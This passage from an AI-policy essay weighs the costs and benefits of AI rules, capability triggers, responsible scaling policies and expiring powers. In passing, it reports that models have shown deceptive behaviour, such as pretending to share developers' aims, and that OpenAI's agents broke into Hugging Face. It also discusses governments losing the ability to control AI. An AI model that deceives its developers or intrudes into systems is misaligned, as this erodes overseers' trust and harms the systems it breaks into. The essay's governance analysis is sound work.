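Legislators can't wait for such indicators to settle the argument, because leaving the law as it is is also a choice. But they can work out how likely a fast transformation would have to be for a particular rule to be worth having, and that threshold varies enormously between rules.

### When a rule is worth its cost

Special governance costs something whichever forecast is right, but much of its benefit may come only if AI transforms society quickly. Let *p* be the probability of a fast transformation, *h* the chance that it leads to catastrophe, *r* the share of that risk the rule removes, and *L* the loss from a catastrophe. The rule is worth its cost *C* when:

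p × h × r × L > C

The rule's expected benefit exceeds its cost when *p* is above the break-even probability, *C* / (*h* × *r* × *L*). The table uses invented round numbers, with *h* at 10% and *L* at $50 trillion, and counts costs over ten years. Most of the cost of state control would come from slower innovation.

| Rule | Cost | Share of risk removed | Expected saving if change is fast | Pays if *p* is above |
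|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | $500 million | 1% | $50 billion | 1% |
| Inspectors who can halt training | $100 billion | 25% | $1.25 trillion | 8% |
| State control of developers | $1 trillion | 40% | $2 trillion | 50% |

With these numbers, someone who put *p* at 20%, Ege Erdil's figure for an intelligence explosion before 2029, would want incident reporting and inspectors but not state control. Someone who put *p* at 60% would want all three.

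Even that second person should hesitate over state control, because a country could use inspectors instead. If it already had them, state control would cost another $900 billion and remove another 15% of the risk. That reduction is worth $750 billion if fast change is certain and less if it isn't, so the extra step never pays. If *h* were 50% instead of 10%, the reduction would be worth up to $3.75 trillion, and the extra step would pay whenever *p* was above 24%. People who agree about how fast AI will develop can therefore disagree about who should control it if they disagree about how dangerous it would be.

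### When the rule itself is dangerous

A government that controls AI developers could do far more harm by abusing its power if AI transformed society than if it didn't. Let *a* be the amount by which the rule raises the chance of such an abuse, and *A* the loss the abuse would cause. The condition becomes:

p × (h × r × L − a × A) > C

Suppose an abuse of power would cost $20 trillion and state control made one 5 percentage points more likely. The expected harm would be $1 trillion. That would halve the $2 trillion saving, and state control would break even only if fast change were certain. At 10 percentage points the saving would disappear, and no forecast could justify the policy. The value of *a* could also be negative, as Leopold Aschenbrenner implied when he called an unchecked chief executive more dangerous than a constitutional government. For incident reporting, *a* is close to zero.

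A safety rule might also increase the risk it is meant to reduce, which would make *r* negative. In their original Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that restricting AI to a few companies would leave many products dependent on the same models. They compare this to the 2000s, when computer worms spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. They also give the example of a developer that lets its chatbot read a user's search history to better judge whether a request is malicious. The chatbot may then refuse more criminals, but it also has access to more private information.

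### Tiny probabilities and vast losses

If *L* is large enough, the calculation can justify almost anything. Suppose that catastrophe means extinction, and that *L* includes ten quadrillion people who might otherwise live in the future, each valued at $1 million. State control would then be worth its cost if *p* were above one in 400 million, a probability nobody can distinguish from zero. The same reasoning can also count against state control. If state control had one chance in 100 million of causing an extinction that private ownership would have avoided, the expected loss would be $100 trillion, a hundred times the policy's ordinary cost.

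Narayanan and Kapoor think governments shouldn't base AI policy on such calculations. A car insurer can estimate the odds of a crash from millions of past ones, and a poker player can calculate the odds of a hand from the cards in the deck, but nobody has a comparable record or model for AI. Forecasters' personal estimates of catastrophe often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor favor policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong.

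One reply is that the probabilities in this debate are not tiny, since even the relatively sceptical Erdil says 20%. The $50 trillion loss in the table is also less than half of a year's world output and leaves out any harm to future generations, so the conclusion that incident reporting is worthwhile does not depend on how we value future lives.

That reply works better for *p* than for *h*, for which there is much less evidence. But a legislator can test how much the conclusion depends on the guess for *h*. If *h* were 1%, incident reporting would be worthwhile when *p* was above 10%, inspectors would be worthwhile when it was above 80%, and state control would never be worthwhile. If *h* were 50%, the thresholds would be 0.2%, 1.6% and 10%. Incident reporting therefore remains worthwhile even if the estimate of *h* is far off, but the case for state control depends on the value of *h*,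 which nobody has measured.

Choosing only policies that are harmless on every forecast would rule out an expensive precaution even if a fast transformation were more likely than not. Someone must also still decide which futures are plausible enough to plan for, which is a judgement about probability even without a number. In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) uses the OECD's scenarios for AI progress to 2030, which range from a plateau to faster progress. The OECD assigns them no probabilities because it thinks the evidence can't rule any of them out. Xavier recommends rules that would remain usable whether progress slows, continues or accelerates.

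### How much warning governments will have

The Collingridge dilemma is that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until those effects are hard to manage. David Collingridge of the University of Aston in Britain described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). By the time people know what harm a technology does, firms and customers depend on it, so changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge wanted societies to introduce technologies in small steps, keep their choices reversible and learn from mistakes while they were still easy to correct, rather than ban whatever they couldn't predict.

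Waiting for clearer evidence is safe only if the time between the warning and the harm is longer than the time it takes to make a law. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not fine the developer of a general-purpose model until August 2026, more than five years later. In the United States, Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It would require audits and incident reports from developers, with duties that depend on a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills got through committee that summer, but none had reached the floor of the House by 17 September. Any of these bills that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse.

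Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder is about 18 months away, less than a third of the five years the European law took. If he is right, a government that starts writing a law when the danger becomes obvious will finish too late. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the change will take decades, five years is a small part of that time, and a law written now might regulate the wrong thing.

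Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks which developments would leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they later wanted to. He lists fifteen and judges five almost impossible to reverse, including better training methods and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which are hard to hide, but running a copy takes only a few. The best downloadable models are files of about one terabyte, small enough for an ordinary hard drive. He expects no clear sign when control becomes impossible, so he wants governments to act early.

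Most of the steps Barnett recommends are fairly cheap. Governments would track where AI chips are, require new chips to report their location, and pay for research on how to detect a large training run without reading everything else on the computers. None of this would stop anyone from developing AI. But Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders want a ban on superintelligence, and opponents of a ban may not want governments to build the means of enforcing one. He would also limit direct sales of chips to small buyers, who could rent computing power from large data centres instead. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably see that as another way of concentrating power in a few companies.

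### Rules that help on any forecast

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay in *Asterisk* that Narayanan and Kapoor wrote with Kokotajlo and two other *AI 2027* writers, listed what they agreed on. Besides disclosure by developers, they wanted independent auditors to test models during and after training, and governments to hire people who understand the technology. They also agreed that rapid AI self-improvement in secret would be dangerous, and that governments should watch for it. Lawyers call this an incompletely theorised agreement, meaning that people support the same rule for different reasons.

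Rivals can agree and still be wrong. The same essay predicted that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently, but about a year after that prediction a model solved a Millennium Prize problem. The case for audits didn't depend on the prediction. If anything, the mistake strengthens the case, because better information would help both groups correct their forecasts.

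Some choices can't satisfy both groups. If AI is a normal technology, freely downloadable models help defenders and limit the power of large companies. If superintelligence is near, such models might put it beyond anyone's control. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge the conflict and would cautiously promote open models while preparing to change course. This approach works for models whose faults people can repair or tolerate, but not for a catastrophically dangerous model that people have already copied.

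### Laws that take effect at a stated capability

A legislature could pass a demanding rule now and have it apply only once AI reaches a specified ability, as with Amodei's capability thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop this idea for companies, explains it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

His main example is a model that gives a terrorist without expert knowledge a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He suggests that "substantial" might mean more than 10%, for somebody with perhaps $50,000 and six months. The developer would have to delay such a model until it reliably refused to help and its weights were protected from theft. People who expect this capability soon would get safeguards soon, while people who never expect it would agree to little more than testing.

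A trigger can greatly reduce the break-even probability. In the earlier example, leaving aside abuse, state control costs $1 trillion and saves $2 trillion if change is fast. If a perfect trigger imposed state control only when change was fast, the country would gain $1 trillion in that case and otherwise pay only for the tests. If the tests cost $10 billion, the law would be worth its cost if *p* were above 1%, compared with 50% without the trigger.

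Real tests make mistakes. Suppose they miss half of the fast transformations and raise a false alarm in a tenth of the other cases. In billions of dollars, the law then pays when:

0.5 × p × 1,000 > 10 + 0.1 × (1 − p) × 1,000

The break-even probability rises to about 18%. The value of a triggered rule therefore depends heavily on how well anyone can measure the trigger.

Computing power is the easiest thing to measure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) compares computing thresholds to the US labour law that exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue from keeping certain records. But a fixed computing threshold gets weaker every year. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would fall below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ in about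 two years at the slowest rate, and in about seven months at the fastest. Regulators could still use computing power as an "initial filter" (*International Agreements on AI Safety*, 2025) to select the models that need closer testing.

Anthropic's experience shows how hard it is to test capabilities directly. The company adopted triggers of this kind in 2023 and rewrote them in February 2026. By then its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge. Anthropic could no longer argue confidently that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. The company also supported a long laboratory trial, whose results were ambiguous too. Anthropic (2026) found that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

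A company that faces new restrictions when its models cross a threshold has a reason to deny that they have crossed it. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that reaching the next level could have forced Anthropic to adopt very costly safeguards or pause development, which gave it an incentive not to declare that it had reached that level. The new policy drops the implied promise to pause. Anthropic argued that a company that paused alone would fall behind less careful rivals. The policy also drops a threshold for models that could do all the work of a junior remote researcher, but keeps the one for a doubling of the pace of AI progress. METR's staff later thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the threshold that was kept. Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient".

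People may also fail to act when a trigger is met. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* lists conditions for a pause that someone might have written in 2020, such as an AI that pretends to share its developers' aims. Models have since met or nearly met all of them, and development has continued. But nobody had adopted these conditions, and some may have been too strict, since models have shown deceptive behaviour without causing a catastrophe. The example is better evidence that people's informal standards shift as they get used to new abilities than that they ignore triggers they have set. A law would at least fix the standard in advance and make any change to it public.

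Karnofsky defends such triggers in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that they don't have to be ironclad to be useful, because a company that would be embarrassed to miss its own standard will work harder on safeguards. There is some evidence for this. Anthropic built filters that block dangerous biological requests in order to meet its standard, and it switched on the stricter safeguards in May 2025 without proof that they were necessary. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one.

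A legislature could also reduce the incentive to cheat. An independent body could run the tests, and the law could phase in safeguards so that crossing one threshold didn't suddenly have drastic consequences for a company. The law could also require safeguards whenever tests failed to rule out a dangerous capability, a standard Anthropic applied in 2025. That would catch more real dangers but also cause more false alarms, which is a reasonable trade-off for safeguards that do little harm when imposed by mistake, but not for state control.

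If a trigger fails completely, someone has to deal with the consequences. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, finds that companies' policies concentrate on preventing disasters and neglect what everyone should do if one happens. Each company would pay for its own preparations, while most of the benefit would go to others. Mengesha proposes response procedures that companies agree on beforehand and a permanent forum for coordination, both modeled on nuclear safety and pandemic planning.

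### Powers that expire

Kapoor and Narayanan fear that emergency powers over AI would become permanent. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay on extraordinary intervention, they point out that AI won't be the last digital technology with dangerous uses, so governments will always have a reason to keep such powers. They note that terrorist attacks after the invention of dynamite led to more surveillance by the FBI.

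Legislators can reduce this danger by making a power expire unless they vote to renew it, though they often do renew it. In 2001 the US Congress gave investigators broader access to business records under section 215 of the Patriot Act. That power was due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress kept renewing it until 2020. The deadlines still forced legislators to reconsider the power, and in 2015 they stopped the government from using it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk.

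An expiry date can also end a law that most people want to keep. A 2015 law that helps companies share information about cyberattacks was set to expire after ten years, and Congress let it lapse for six weeks in autumn 2025 during a budget dispute. A draft AI bill from June 2026 would extend the 2015 law through fiscal year 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

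The same draft, by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would override state laws on AI development for three years. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Whether three years is a short time depends on the forecast. If Congress passed such a bill in mid-2027, the override would last until mid-2030. That would matter little if AI took decades to change society, but on Kokotajlo's median forecast it would cover the arrival of the automated coder and the two years after it. Congress could add a condition that ended the override early if, for example, evaluators found AI research moving four times as fast as before. Xavier recommends reviewing AI rules every three or six months, which would also make the original end date less important.

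An expiry date works better for regulation than for public ownership. If an inspector's power to halt training lapses, the company can resume work the next day. A government that had nationalised a developer would have to find buyers and disentangle the company's models from the army and intelligence agencies. Officials who relied on those models would have strong reason to oppose the sale.

### Ownership terms that depend on profit

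The Windfall Clause uses profit as a trigger: a company gives away part of its profits only if they become enormous. Profit is a better trigger than capability in one respect, because auditors have long experience measuring it. But a company can still postpone profits by reinvesting them, or move them abroad.

Such terms are useful for sharing wealth but can't protect against a dangerous model, which may arrive long before the profits do. OpenAI was still making heavy losses when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Companies may also remove the terms before they apply, as OpenAI did when it dropped the cap on investors' returns. The terms therefore need an enforcer who doesn't depend on the company for money and can refuse to renegotiate.
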